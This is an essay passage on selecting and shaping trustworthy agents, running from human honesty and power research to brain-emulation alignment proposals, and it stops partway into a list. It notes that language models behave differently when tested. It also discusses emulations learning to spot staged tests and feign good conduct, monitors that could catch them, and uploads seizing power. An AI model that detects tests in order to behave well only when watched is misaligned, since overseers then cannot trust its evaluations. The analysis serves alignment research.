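The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to divide 136 children, with an average age of 22 months, into two groups. One group went to foster families the researchers had found and trained. The other stayed in the usual care, but the researchers let the authorities move those children to families later, and many did move, so the trial probably understates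 the benefit of a family.

In early adulthood, the foster group's IQ scores were 9 points higher on average. Zhou and colleagues report that in adolescence the group scored about 0.3 SD lower on a measure of aggression, rule-breaking and substance misuse. Jenna Somers, writing for Vanderbilt University, reports that the benefits of foster care remained stable into adolescence, unlike those of most programmes for children.

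The trial also measured callousness at age 12. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that average scores did not differ significantly, but children in usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off for concern. Few children scored above it, so the true ratio could be much smaller. Boys benefited most, and the effect seemed to depend on how carers had responded to their distress, with no sign that general warmth mattered. If the finding is right, one of the most heritable antisocial traits is also sensitive to very early care. It may be much less sensitive later. In another trial in the same review, a six-week compassion course for teenagers in foster care had no significant effect on callousness.

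The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania after the government fell in December 1989. Most had entered an institution in their first few months, so how long they stayed depended largely on their age when foreigners could adopt them. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that the extra risk of problems was almost entirely confined to children who had spent more than six months in an institution. Some of those children still had problems in their twenties, after two decades in ordinary families. The most characteristic were features of autism, overfamiliarity with strangers, inattention and overactivity, none of which is a form of cruelty or dishonesty.

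Both studies show what happens when children lack something that nearly all other children get. They are weaker evidence that an exceptionally good home would produce an exceptionally good person, and nobody knows whether it would. Byrnes suggests that a child of David Burns, a well-known CBT therapist, might learn to handle emotions unusually well and keep the skill for life. Such parents are so rare that twin studies could not detect their influence.

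### Tests of honesty

Choosing people can work whatever the cause of their differences, as long as the differences last and a test can detect them. Many employers use integrity tests, which are questionnaires meant to predict theft and other misconduct at work. Some include direct questions about attitudes to stealing, while others resemble personality tests. Sackett explains in *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection* that the purpose of integrity tests is to reduce misconduct across a whole workforce, which is a lower standard than judging each applicant correctly.

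The usual measure of such a test is its validity, the correlation between test scores and later conduct. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) pooled 665 such correlations and found an average validity of 0.41 for supervisors' ratings of job performance. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with stricter rules about which studies to include. For job performance, it found a validity of 0.27 in studies by the companies that sell the tests and 0.12 in other studies. For misconduct, validity was 0.42 when employees reported their own behaviour, 0.11 when other people reported it and 0.15 in employers' records.

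These results started a dispute that filled much of one issue of the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012), Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran objected that the new analysis used only part of the available data and included scales that weren't integrity tests. Van Iddekinge and his co-authors replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the earlier studies they could obtain met their criteria.

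The gap between publishers and outsiders looks like the developer effect in trials of social programmes. The gap between self-reports and records is harder to interpret. Someone who claims on the test never to have stolen will probably claim the same on a later questionnaire, which inflates the self-report figure. But employers catch few of the people who steal from them, just as courts convict people of few of their crimes, so records probably understate how well the tests work. The true validity for predicting misconduct is probably between 0.15 and 0.4.

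Personality tests have similar strengths and weaknesses. In 2019 Jan Luca Pletzer and colleagues pooled studies of misconduct at work and found that misconduct was most closely linked to low honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. Together with five other broad traits, it explained about a third of the differences in misconduct, but most of the studies relied on employees' reports about themselves. There is also some evidence from behaviour. In 2018 Daniel Heck and colleagues reanalysed 16 experiments with 5,002 people and found that those who scored low on honesty-humility cheated more for money.

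### Predicting violence

Prisons and secure hospitals use checklists to estimate who will be violent. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed such tools in 73 samples with 24,827 people. Among people the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% went on to be violent, compared with 9% of those rated low risk. The tools are therefore better at identifying people who are probably safe than people who are dangerous.

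Newer tools have not clearly done better. *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients* tested two of them on people leaving medium-security units in the UK, and neither predicted well who would be violent over the next year. One, a revision of an older checklist, did worse than the original had in earlier studies. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) note in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* that secure hospitals use such tools routinely despite uncertainty about the extent and quality of the evidence.

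Predicting violence over a single day is much easier. *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment* describes a study of a six-item checklist on which staff record whether a patient is, for example, confused, irritable or making threats. A patient who became violent had a 93% chance of scoring higher than one who did not. But the checklist detects a passing state, so it is little help in choosing someone for the next ten years.

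### How much selection can achieve

Animal breeders and psychologists use the same formula for the benefit of choosing the highest scorers:

gain = validity × selection intensity

Selecting people by a test score raises the group's average disposition above the population's by the selection intensity multiplied by the test's correlation with the true disposition. Selection intensity is how far the chosen group's average test score lies above the population's, and both it and the gain are measured in standard deviations (SD). For the top 1% on a bell curve, the intensity is 2.67. If the test is weak, with a correlation of 0.2, the gain is 0.2 × 2.67, or about 0.53 SD, which is more than twice the effect of a good therapy programme.

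The table shows how the gain varies, and how many of those chosen are still more than two SD below the population average.

| Who is chosen | Selection intensity | Gain, validity 0.2 | Still very low, validity 0.2 | Gain, validity 0.4 | Still very low, validity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 0 | 2.3% |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.16 SD | 1.4% | 0.32 SD | 0.7% |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.35 SD | 0.8% | 0.70 SD | 0.2% |
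| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.53 SD | 0.5% | 1.07 SD | 0.05% |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.67 SD | 0.3% | 1.35 SD | 0.01% |

If a test has a validity of 0.2, choosing the top 1% of scorers still leaves about one person in 200 with a very bad disposition. Choosing the top 0.1% only reduces this to about one in 300, while keeping the top 1% but doubling the validity to 0.4 reduces it to about one in 2,000. Improving the test therefore helps much more than finding more applicants. An employer with a thousand staff can plan for a few bad ones, but someone choosing a single person to emulate and copy would be relying entirely on that one choice.

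Selection also doesn't change the people it rejects. A shop that doesn't hire a thief has less theft, but the thief may steal from the shop next door. Therapy can reduce total crime, but selection mostly moves it elsewhere, unless the job gives people unusual opportunities to do harm.

### Faking

The calculation assumes that both test scores and dispositions follow bell curves, that the test works as well at the top of the range as in the middle, and that nobody fakes. The last assumption is certainly false. In 2006 Scott Birkeland and colleagues found that job applicants scored 0.45 SD higher on conscientiousness than people who were not applying for a job. Faking distorts the ranking because some people exaggerate much more than others, and dishonest people are more willing to do it. If everyone exaggerated equally, the ranking would stay the same.

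Faking does the most damage when selection is strictest. Suppose 2% of applicants work out the ideal answers and get perfect scores, and their true disposition is on average one SD worse than the population's. An employer who hires the top 1% will then hire only fakers, and the gain of 0.53 SD becomes a loss of 1 SD. An employer who hires the top half will give fakers only 4% of the places and keep most of the benefit.

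Faking has not made integrity tests useless. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* found that they still predicted misconduct among real applicants, even when self-reported misconduct was excluded. But those employers mostly needed to avoid the worst applicants, and the applicants stood to gain only an ordinary job. People would have much stronger reasons to fake if they stood to gain great power, and a questionnaire would be a poor defence. A person's record over many years is harder to fake, especially if it includes personal sacrifices. Giving a kidney to a stranger, for example, is stronger evidence than any set of questionnaire answers.

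## How monitoring, incentives, norms and power change behaviour

A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger is probably kind, but she gives it in a hospital, under the rule of law, with friends and family watching. Employers and voters see how people behave in one setting and then put them in another. Doing so is safe only if good conduct depends mostly on the person rather than the setting.

### How consistent people are

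In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American children chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, children marked their own exam papers after the researchers had secretly copied their answers. Other tests involved party games, homework and money. A child who cheated in one kind of test was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, with an average correlation of about 0.23. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn to be honest or dishonest in particular situations, and that honesty is not a single trait.

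Later psychologists replied that a single test is a poor measure of anybody. In 1979 Seymour Epstein reported that people's behaviour on one day usually had a correlation below 0.3 with their behaviour on another, but that averages over about two weeks were much more stable, often with correlations of around 0.8. If the correlation between any two tests is *r*, then the correlation between the average of *k* tests and the average of *k* others is

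*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With Hartshorne and May's 0.23 and ten tests, this gives 0.75, so a child's average honesty is fairly stable. But that average has a correlation of only 0.42 with what the child does in one new test, and adding more tests could not raise this above 0.48. A long record is therefore a good guide to how someone will handle many small temptations, but a much worse guide to a single large one.

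Past behaviour predicts future behaviour better when the new situation resembles the old one. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (2025), Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues gave 1,916 people three chances to lie for a reward, up to three years apart. The task and the size of the reward varied, and some people could win money while others could escape tedious work. People were strongly consistent in most cases. But in all three situations, lying brought a reward and nobody could trace the lie. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, Thielmann warns against generalising too freely from one situation to another.

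### Cheating when nobody can tell

People often tell the truth even when lying would earn them more and nobody could catch them, contrary to what economists once assumed. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. Participants privately rolled a die or tossed a coin, and earned more for reporting some results than others. On average they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference.

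That doesn't mean three quarters of people are honest. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig pooled 565 experiments in *The Truth About Lies* and estimated that about half of participants lied in three common kinds of task and 30% in a fourth, the coin toss. Many liars claimed less than they could have, for example by reporting a die roll of two as a five instead of a six. These estimates are uncertain because the paper found substantial signs of publication bias.

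People seem to care about being seen as honest as well as being honest. In one of their own experiments, Abeler and colleagues had a computer make the random draw so that they could later check who had lied. Participants exaggerated less, even though lying could not count against them later.

People also lie more when they have an excuse. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) report in *The science of honesty* that people lie more when the lie benefits somebody else, and that when people could gain only by lying together, about a fifth lied as much as they could. Making someone kinder could therefore make them less honest, at least when a lie would help their friends.

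People may behave better outside the laboratory. Gerlach and colleagues found less lying in field experiments than in laboratory ones. In 2019 Alain Cohn and colleagues reported handing in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing about $13. In three countries the researchers also tried wallets containing about $94, and staff contacted the owners of 72% of those. Perhaps keeping a larger sum feels more like theft. But officials such as finance ministers face far larger temptations than $94, and nobody has run such an experiment with millions of dollars.

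### Enforcement, and what happens without it

People evade far more tax when only they know what they earned. In 2011 Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported on audits of about 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Evasion was well under 1% for income that employers and banks had reported to the authorities, and around 40% for income that only the taxpayer reported. The type of income predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics such as age and sex did, although the self-employed may differ from other people.

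Frequent checks seem to work better than harsh penalties. Shalvi and colleagues describe an experiment by Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues in which participants were repeatedly tempted to lie. Frequent small fines reduced lying far more than rare large ones with the same expected cost, especially among the people who had lied most. In tax experiments, people often cheat more just after an audit, apparently because they don't expect another soon.

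Removing enforcement can quickly undo its effects. In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested Denmark's police force. According to the Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes, robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month in 1943 to about a hundred, even though courts punished the few robbers they convicted more severely than before. Fraud and embezzlement, where the victim usually knows who did it, did not rise much. Wartime hardship may have contributed to the robberies, but it would probably have increased fraud too.

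Some people behave well without enforcement. Until late 2002, immunity let diplomats in New York ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that Kuwait's diplomats averaged about 250 unpaid tickets a year each, while Norway's and Sweden's had none. The Scandinavians had brought their habits from home, and diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more unpaid tickets. When the city began taking away offenders' diplomatic number plates, violations fell by about 98% almost at once, presumably without any change in the diplomats' character.

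Penalties can also worsen the behaviour they are meant to discourage, even after they are removed. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, but the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy.

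### Norms

La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries*, review attempts to change norms and offer a simple framework for them. They write the satisfaction a person gets from an action as

*u* = *f*(*v*, *y*, *p*)

where *v* is how much the person values the action for its own sake, *y* is the material payoff, and *p* is the share of other people who do the same. Compassion training, for example, tries to change *v*. Fines and audits change *y*, and norm campaigns often try to change *p*, or what people believe it to be.

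People can act differently once they learn that others share their views. In an experiment in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found that most of the young married men they surveyed privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. A few months later, 16% of the wives of men who were told the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

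This approach works only if people privately favour the behaviour and care what others think. Abeler and colleagues used hypothetical results to shift participants' estimates of how common high reports were by more than 20 percentage points, but the participants lied roughly as much as before.

La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott also discuss Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's theory of when payments backfire. Paying people to do something admirable that few others do, such as donating a kidney, makes them look as if they did it for the money, which reduces the admiration that is part of their reward. Incentives work better for things nearly everyone does, such as paying their bus fare, because the few who still refuse look worse.

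The effects of a temporary push seem to fade more often than they last. Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers studied letters that told American households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. When the letters stopped after two years, the energy savings shrank by 10–20% a year. That is slow for this field, perhaps because some households had bought better appliances or formed new habits. In principle, a temporary push could have a permanent effect if people copy one another. Almost everyone littering and almost nobody littering could then both be stable in the same town, and a campaign that got enough people to change might move the town from one to the other.

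### Does power corrupt?

Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." His claim is part of the case against trusting an uploaded person with great power. It is hard to test, because people who hold power differ from those who don't, and corrupt people may want power more.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by assigning power at random. In their first experiment, 162 Swiss business students became leaders who decided how much money they and their followers received. The followers were in the same room but had no say. Some leaders had one follower and others three, and some had an extra, more lucrative selfish option. Every selfish option cost the followers more in total than the leader gained.

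| Leader's situation | Most the leader could gain | What that cost each follower | Estimated share who chose a selfish option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 50 points | 60 points | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 50 points | 20 points | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 150 points | 180 points | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 150 points | 60 points | 78% |

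In a second experiment, participants first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish option. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders, who made 15 decisions each, and partway through gave some of them more followers and later the extra option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47% of those with little power never chose a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone, though the experiment did not change anyone's hormones.

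These results show that people take more when they have more power, but not necessarily that power changes their character. As the table shows, adding followers spread the same total loss over three people, so taking the money harmed each of them less. Adding an option tripled the possible gain. In the second experiment, the extra followers alone had only a borderline effect (p = 0.06), and most of the increase in selfishness came with the new option. The leaders may have had the same motives throughout but faced a bigger temptation. Powerful people outside the laboratory also face bigger temptations, which suggests limiting what leaders can take as well as choosing them carefully.

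Other laboratory evidence is weaker. Bendahan and colleagues note that many studies only ask people to imagine or remember having power, usually with little at stake, and that participants may guess what the researchers expect. In the most famous study, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. The experiment has since largely lost credibility as evidence. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier used the archives to show that the experimenters had coached the guards. The volunteers may also have been unusual. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two advertisements for a psychological study, only one of which mentioned prison life. People who answered that one scored higher on aggressiveness and narcissism, and lower on empathy, than those who answered the other.

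### People in office

Some studies of office-holders can separate the effect of power from the traits of people who seek it. Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig compared winners and runners-up in close Indian state elections, who had all wanted office and differed mainly in luck. The winners' wealth grew 3–5% a year faster, though some of that gain may have come from legal opportunities that office brings. In Brazil, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used federal audits to show that mayors who could stand for re-election stole 27% less than those in their final term. Power alone can't explain that difference, because both groups held the same office.

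Whether dishonest people seek government jobs seems to depend on the country. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that Indian students who appeared to cheat in a dice game were more likely to want a government job. In Denmark, where officials are much less corrupt, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite. If the same is true of other kinds of power, a position that offers easy gains will attract people who want them, and screening will have to counteract that.

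Leopold II's reign shows how the same person ruled under two very different systems. He was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, under a constitution and an elected parliament, and for 23 years of his reign he also ruled the Congo as his own property, with almost no legal limits. Belgium gained wider voting rights and laws protecting workers while he was king. In the Congo, his agents used hostage-taking, mutilation and killing to force people to collect rubber, and historians think that millions died from violence, hunger and disease. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses the case to argue that institutions matter more than a ruler's character. But Leopold may also have cared less about Africans than about Belgians, in which case the lack of restraint let him act on a disposition he already had.

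### Beyond the human range

Even Leopold depended on officers, soldiers and shipping clerks. One of those clerks, E. D. Morel, noticed that ships took guns to the Congo and brought back rubber, and he helped start the campaign that ended Leopold's rule there. Every dictator needs people who could refuse an order or join a coup. An advanced AI might think much faster than its overseers, run as thousands of cooperating copies and be very hard to punish. No human has been in that position, so all this evidence comes from people with far less power than such an AI might have.

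Security from punishment could make behaviour worse or better. People who need nothing from others have less reason to treat them well, and the rise in robberies in Copenhagen suggests that behaviour may get worse without the threat of punishment. But rulers often kill rivals because they fear losing power, and a ruler with nothing to fear would lack that motive. Small experiments can't settle which effect would be stronger, because researchers can't give a volunteer real impunity and control over millions of people. A simulation would be convincing only if the subject believed it was real. The same problem arises with AI, since some language models behave differently when they recognise a test.

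## Brain emulations: copying, resetting, testing and editing a person

Researchers can't convince a human volunteer that he controls a country, but they might convince a brain emulation, because everything it saw and heard would come from a computer. They could also copy the emulation, reset it to an earlier state and edit its brain directly. Researchers can't do any of these things with human volunteers, which is partly why human trials are small and slow and have many dropouts.

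### How far emulation has come

Nobody has faithfully emulated the brain of any animal. An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its neurons' activity, and a computer model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no experiment has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Even in a worm with about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover roughly half. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single connections is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

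Maps of small brains are improving quickly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon posted videos of the "fly" playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains why nobody has uploaded a fly. The map shows which neurons connect and how many connections they share, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each neuron. The model in one popular video was trained on a single song, could not play others and made little use of what the fly was supposed to see.

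Max Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, guesses in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but thinks it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects it to be generic, because scientists will have to combine data from many brains. Copying a particular person, with her memories and character, would be harder. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a review which found that the accuracy of such a copy depends on how much of the living brain scientists can measure, as well as on computing power.

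This matters for alignment because a generic emulation has no original whose treatment of other people over the past thirty years we could check. The proposals below mostly assume faithful copies of particular people, often called uploads.

### What people have proposed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested using the digital equivalent of drugs to adjust the motives an emulation inherits from a human. He called this "emulation modulation" and left open whether it could set motives precisely enough to keep the emulation safe as it became far more intelligent.

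Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, thought the idea did not fit with the book's other methods. Drugs are crude, whereas those methods try to give an AI exactly the right goal, because a small error could be disastrous in a very powerful system. She asked whether a virtual drug could turn someone who wants a flawed version of human happiness into someone who wants what people would choose on reflection. She argued that scientists who could make such a drug would probably understand values well enough to specify them in other ways, so the problem would already be mostly solved.

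Digital editing could be far more precise than a real drug, because a developer could change a single connection and leave the rest alone. But it is hard to know which connections to change. Grace's objection is therefore strong for values but weaker for traits such as impulsiveness, which existing drugs already reduce in some people. Developers might learn to make an emulation calmer long before they could change her values.

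*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes an approach that requires less understanding. Developers would try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, test the results, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. They could test simulated drugs, surgery and genetic changes in the same way. Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

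Shulman presents these methods mainly as a way to make emulations more productive, but notes that they could also produce emulations with trusted motives. Developers would give the copies exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations, inspect their software directly, and save a copy that passed. Each working copy would start from that saved state, run for a limited time, and be replaced by a fresh one before experience could change its values.

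The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of future machines. He argued in 2009 that someone choosing a country to retire to would care less about how its people answered a survey of values than about whether they obeyed the law and respected property. Similarly, he said, humans could live comfortably among far more capable machines with strange values, as long as everyone used the same law to settle disputes.

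Denmark's experience without police supports Hanson's view that law enforcement matters a lot. But his argument is strongest if the machines need the law to keep peace among themselves, because robbing humans would then endanger a system they rely on. A million copies of one person who trust one another would need the law much less, so Hanson's proposal is safer in a world of many different emulations than in one where a single person's copies do most of the work.

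### Larger trials, and a new kind of evidence

Copying would make trials larger and easier to control. Most men in the Australian sertraline trial stopped taking their tablets regularly, but an emulation would receive every dose of a digital drug. Control copies could receive a dummy edit that changed nothing, and neither they nor the people rating them would know it was a dummy. If a programme depended on a rare kind of counsellor, as Becoming a Man may, developers could emulate and copy one.

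A trial can also be too small to detect a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, with the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

people. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people needed. The last column of the table uses Schons's estimate that running even a simple model of a human brain would take about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI.

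| True effect | Subjects per group | Subjects in total | GPUs needed to run all the copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 | 126 | 2.5 million |
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 780 | 16 million |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 3,140 | 63 million |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 12,600 | 250 million |

Most trials of therapy for prisoners were too small to detect an effect of 0.2 SD reliably, and hardly any trial of a moral education programme could detect 0.05 SD. Copies would eventually make large enough trials cheap, but not at first. A developer with only enough hardware for one emulation would have to run the copies one after another. At human speed, putting 780 copies through a ten-week course would take 150 years.

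A trial could need fewer copies than the table shows. Much of the variance in an ordinary trial comes from differences between people, which obscure the programme's effect. Copies of one person start out identical, so they differ only in what happens to them afterwards. If differences between people account for half of the variance in an outcome, a trial on copies needs half as many subjects to detect the same change.

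Copies would also let developers measure how a programme affects an individual. A human cannot be in both the treated group and the control group, but developers could run copies of the same emulated person with and without the programme, and repeat this many times. This is probably the greatest scientific advantage of emulation, because alignment depends more on how a particular mind behaves than on averages.

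However, a trial on 6,300 copies of one person shows only how a programme affects that person. Shulman acknowledges that some of the techniques developers discover may work only on the person they tested. Suppose that a programme's average effect is 0.2 SD and that its effects on different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 16% of people would then get worse, and a trial on one person's copies could not reveal this, however many copies it used. To estimate the average effect to within 0.1 SD, developers would have to scan about 15 people chosen at random. The problem would matter much less if they planned to use only copies of the woman they tested.

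Copying doesn't remove researchers' biases either, and it could produce more false discoveries by making experiments easy. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 useless teaching methods, each with 390 copies per group. Through luck alone, the best method will appear to improve behaviour by about 0.23 SD, as much as a good therapy programme does. The developer could guard against this by testing that method again on fresh copies. That would be far easier than repeating a ten-year study in Liberia, but a company in a hurry to sell its emulations might skip the retest.

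### Stopping the clock

Resets would largely solve the problem of fade-out. An emulation reset every evening to her state on the last day of her course would keep whatever she had gained, and she couldn't slowly pick up bad habits from colleagues.

She also couldn't remember what she had done the day before. That may be acceptable for short, separate tasks, such as checking a tax return. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests letting an emulation learn what she needs, saving her again and making working copies from the new state. But each new save also keeps any change in her values that happened while she was learning. Resets therefore protect less against drift the more she needs to learn, and the developers would have to test her again after each save.

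Resets would also prevent the improvement that most people make without help as they leave early adulthood. If developers copied someone at 22 and kept resetting her, she would keep the character she had at 22. It would therefore make sense to copy people in middle age, or to let an emulation live for some years before saving the version that resets restore.

Competition might push developers to take risks with her character anyway. Shulman expects emulations to compete so fiercely for work that even a modest gain in productivity could determine which of them can afford the hardware to keep running. If an edit made workers faster but slightly more likely to go mad or change their values, a company that refused to use it could lose its business to one that used it.

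### Teaching emulations to pass the test

Shulman's plan to keep the best performers has the same weakness as hiring the highest scorers on an honesty questionnaire. Some copies will score well because they have become more honest, and others because they have learned to recognise a staged temptation. The developers can't tell them apart by their scores, so after many generations the surviving copies could be excellent at spotting tests.

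This could happen even if developers erased every copy's memory of earlier tests, because choosing which copies survive would have much the same effect as letting them learn from the tests. The copies would also have an unusually strong reason to cheat. Job applicants exaggerate their conscientiousness just to get a job, and an emulation who knew how the process worked might expect to be deleted if she failed.

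Developers would have better defences than an employer has. They could keep some staged situations out of the selection process and use them only for a final check. They could also control everything a copy sees, so a test could look exactly like real life. But an intelligent person who knew such tests existed could never be sure any situation was real. She might behave well all the time, or only until she met an opportunity she thought was too strange or too costly to fake.

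Inspecting the software could help developers catch a copy who was only pretending. They would have a complete record of her brain's activity, which no court or employer has ever had, but they would also need to understand it. Neuroscientists now have the full wiring of a fly's brain and still have to guess many of the numbers they need to simulate it. Nobody yet knows what disloyalty looks like in the activity of a human brain's 86 billion neurons.

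### Failing together

Even good tests leave some risk, and copies of one person are likely to fail together. Suppose one person in a hundred would abuse a certain kind of power. If 1,000 different people hold that power, about ten will abuse it, and the other 990 may be able to stop them. If 1,000 copies of one person hold it, there is a 99% chance that none will abuse it and a 1% chance that nearly all will. The expected number of abusers is about ten in both cases, but if the copies do abuse the power, there may be nobody left to object.

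Rare situations cause a similar problem. If an emulation behaves well in 10,000 independent staged situations, her developers can be 95% confident that she fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 situations of that kind. A million copies who each faced one such situation a day could still fail up to 300 times a day. The estimate also covers only the kinds of situation the developers thought to test. If they didn't test something, such as a clever new argument for breaking the rules, and it convinces one copy, the others are likely to be convinced too.

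Human institutions rely on differences between people, because some people may refuse an order. Shulman points out that copies of one saved emulation could staff an entire army, police force and civil service, and that regularly replacing them with fresh copies would keep their views from changing. These copies could uphold a democratic constitution or a permanent dictatorship, depending on whom the rulers chose to copy.

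He also describes a partial solution. Two countries that distrusted each other could have joint teams of their own emulations enforce a treaty, with each member able to raise the alarm independently. For such a team to fail unnoticed, emulations of at least two different people would have to go wrong together. If each had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the risk of both doing so would be one in 10,000. The chances would not be fully independent, because people share many weaknesses. In the Swiss experiment on power, for example, most of the leaders who faced the strongest temptation gave in to it.

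### Would an upload be safe without any changes?

All this effort would be unnecessary if a faithful copy of an ordinary person were already safe. Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, defends a version of that view in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). What Wyeth calls weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from, and would protect that person if it became all-powerful. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that an emulation could act almost perfectly on its original's wishes. Wyeth is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one roughly holds for some people but not others. Wyeth also suspects most emulations would drift away from their originals over time unless someone took steps to prevent it.

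Roger Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* (2023) that human uploads are not aligned, because humans are not aligned with one another. Joseph Stalin had human desires, but that did not make him want what was good for other people. In Dearnaley's view, a truly aligned agent would have no selfish wishes, a standard that even devoted parents don't meet. Uploads who could speed themselves up and improve their own intelligence would have more power than any human has had, and whoever improved fastest could dominate everyone else, including the other uploads. Dearnaley concludes that uploading is more dangerous than AI, and that people should first build an aligned AI that can police the uploads.

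Wyeth and Dearnaley disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by alignment. Wyeth asks whether an emulation would serve its original, and rejects the idea of alignment with "human values" in general, while Dearnaley asks whether it would serve everyone. An upload of Stalin could be perfectly loyal to Stalin and still endanger everyone else. Even strong upload sufficiency would therefore protect the public only if the original was trustworthy or other people could restrain the upload.

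Wyeth proposes uploading more than ten people once the technology has been well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone, hoping that the decent ones could band together against any who turn out to be dangerous. Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, replied that he was afraid of people doing terrible things with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. He thought that uploading carefully selected people might be somewhat acceptable, but it frightened him more than his own plan of a long pause in AI development, partly because "power corrupts". He also doubted that the first uploads would choose to share their position. Wyeth agreed that preventing atrocities would be a serious challenge and proposed careful selection and regulation.

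The evidence from humans supports Dai's worry, since people in experiments took more as the temptation grew, and people in office often do the same. But it doesn't support Dearnaley's suggestion that only an angel would be safe. Ordinary, somewhat selfish people run hospitals and courts fairly well when others can check and dismiss them. The first upload would probably be in a similar position. If it ran at human speed on 20,000 processors that somebody else could switch off, it would have less power than many government ministers. The danger would grow as developers made uploads faster, more intelligent and more numerous, and at each step they would have to decide whether the uploads' good behaviour so far justified continuing.

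One reader of Dearnaley's essay suggested a harsher plan for an emergency in which nobody could align ordinary AI. Developers would experiment on an upload, edit it and monitor it constantly. The reader expected the result to be much better aligned than an artificial network, which scientists understand less well. They admitted that enslaving and experimenting on a human mind was dystopian, but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it.

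### The people in the experiment

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) examines what such a plan would mean for the emulation, using the example of an imagined company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. By the end of the process, she is conscious and at least as capable as a normal adult. The company repeatedly tricks her into believing that she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her brain until she behaves. It deletes many versions of her. It also puts her through bereavement and betrayal to check that her loyalty survives.

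Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company probably wrongs Emma:

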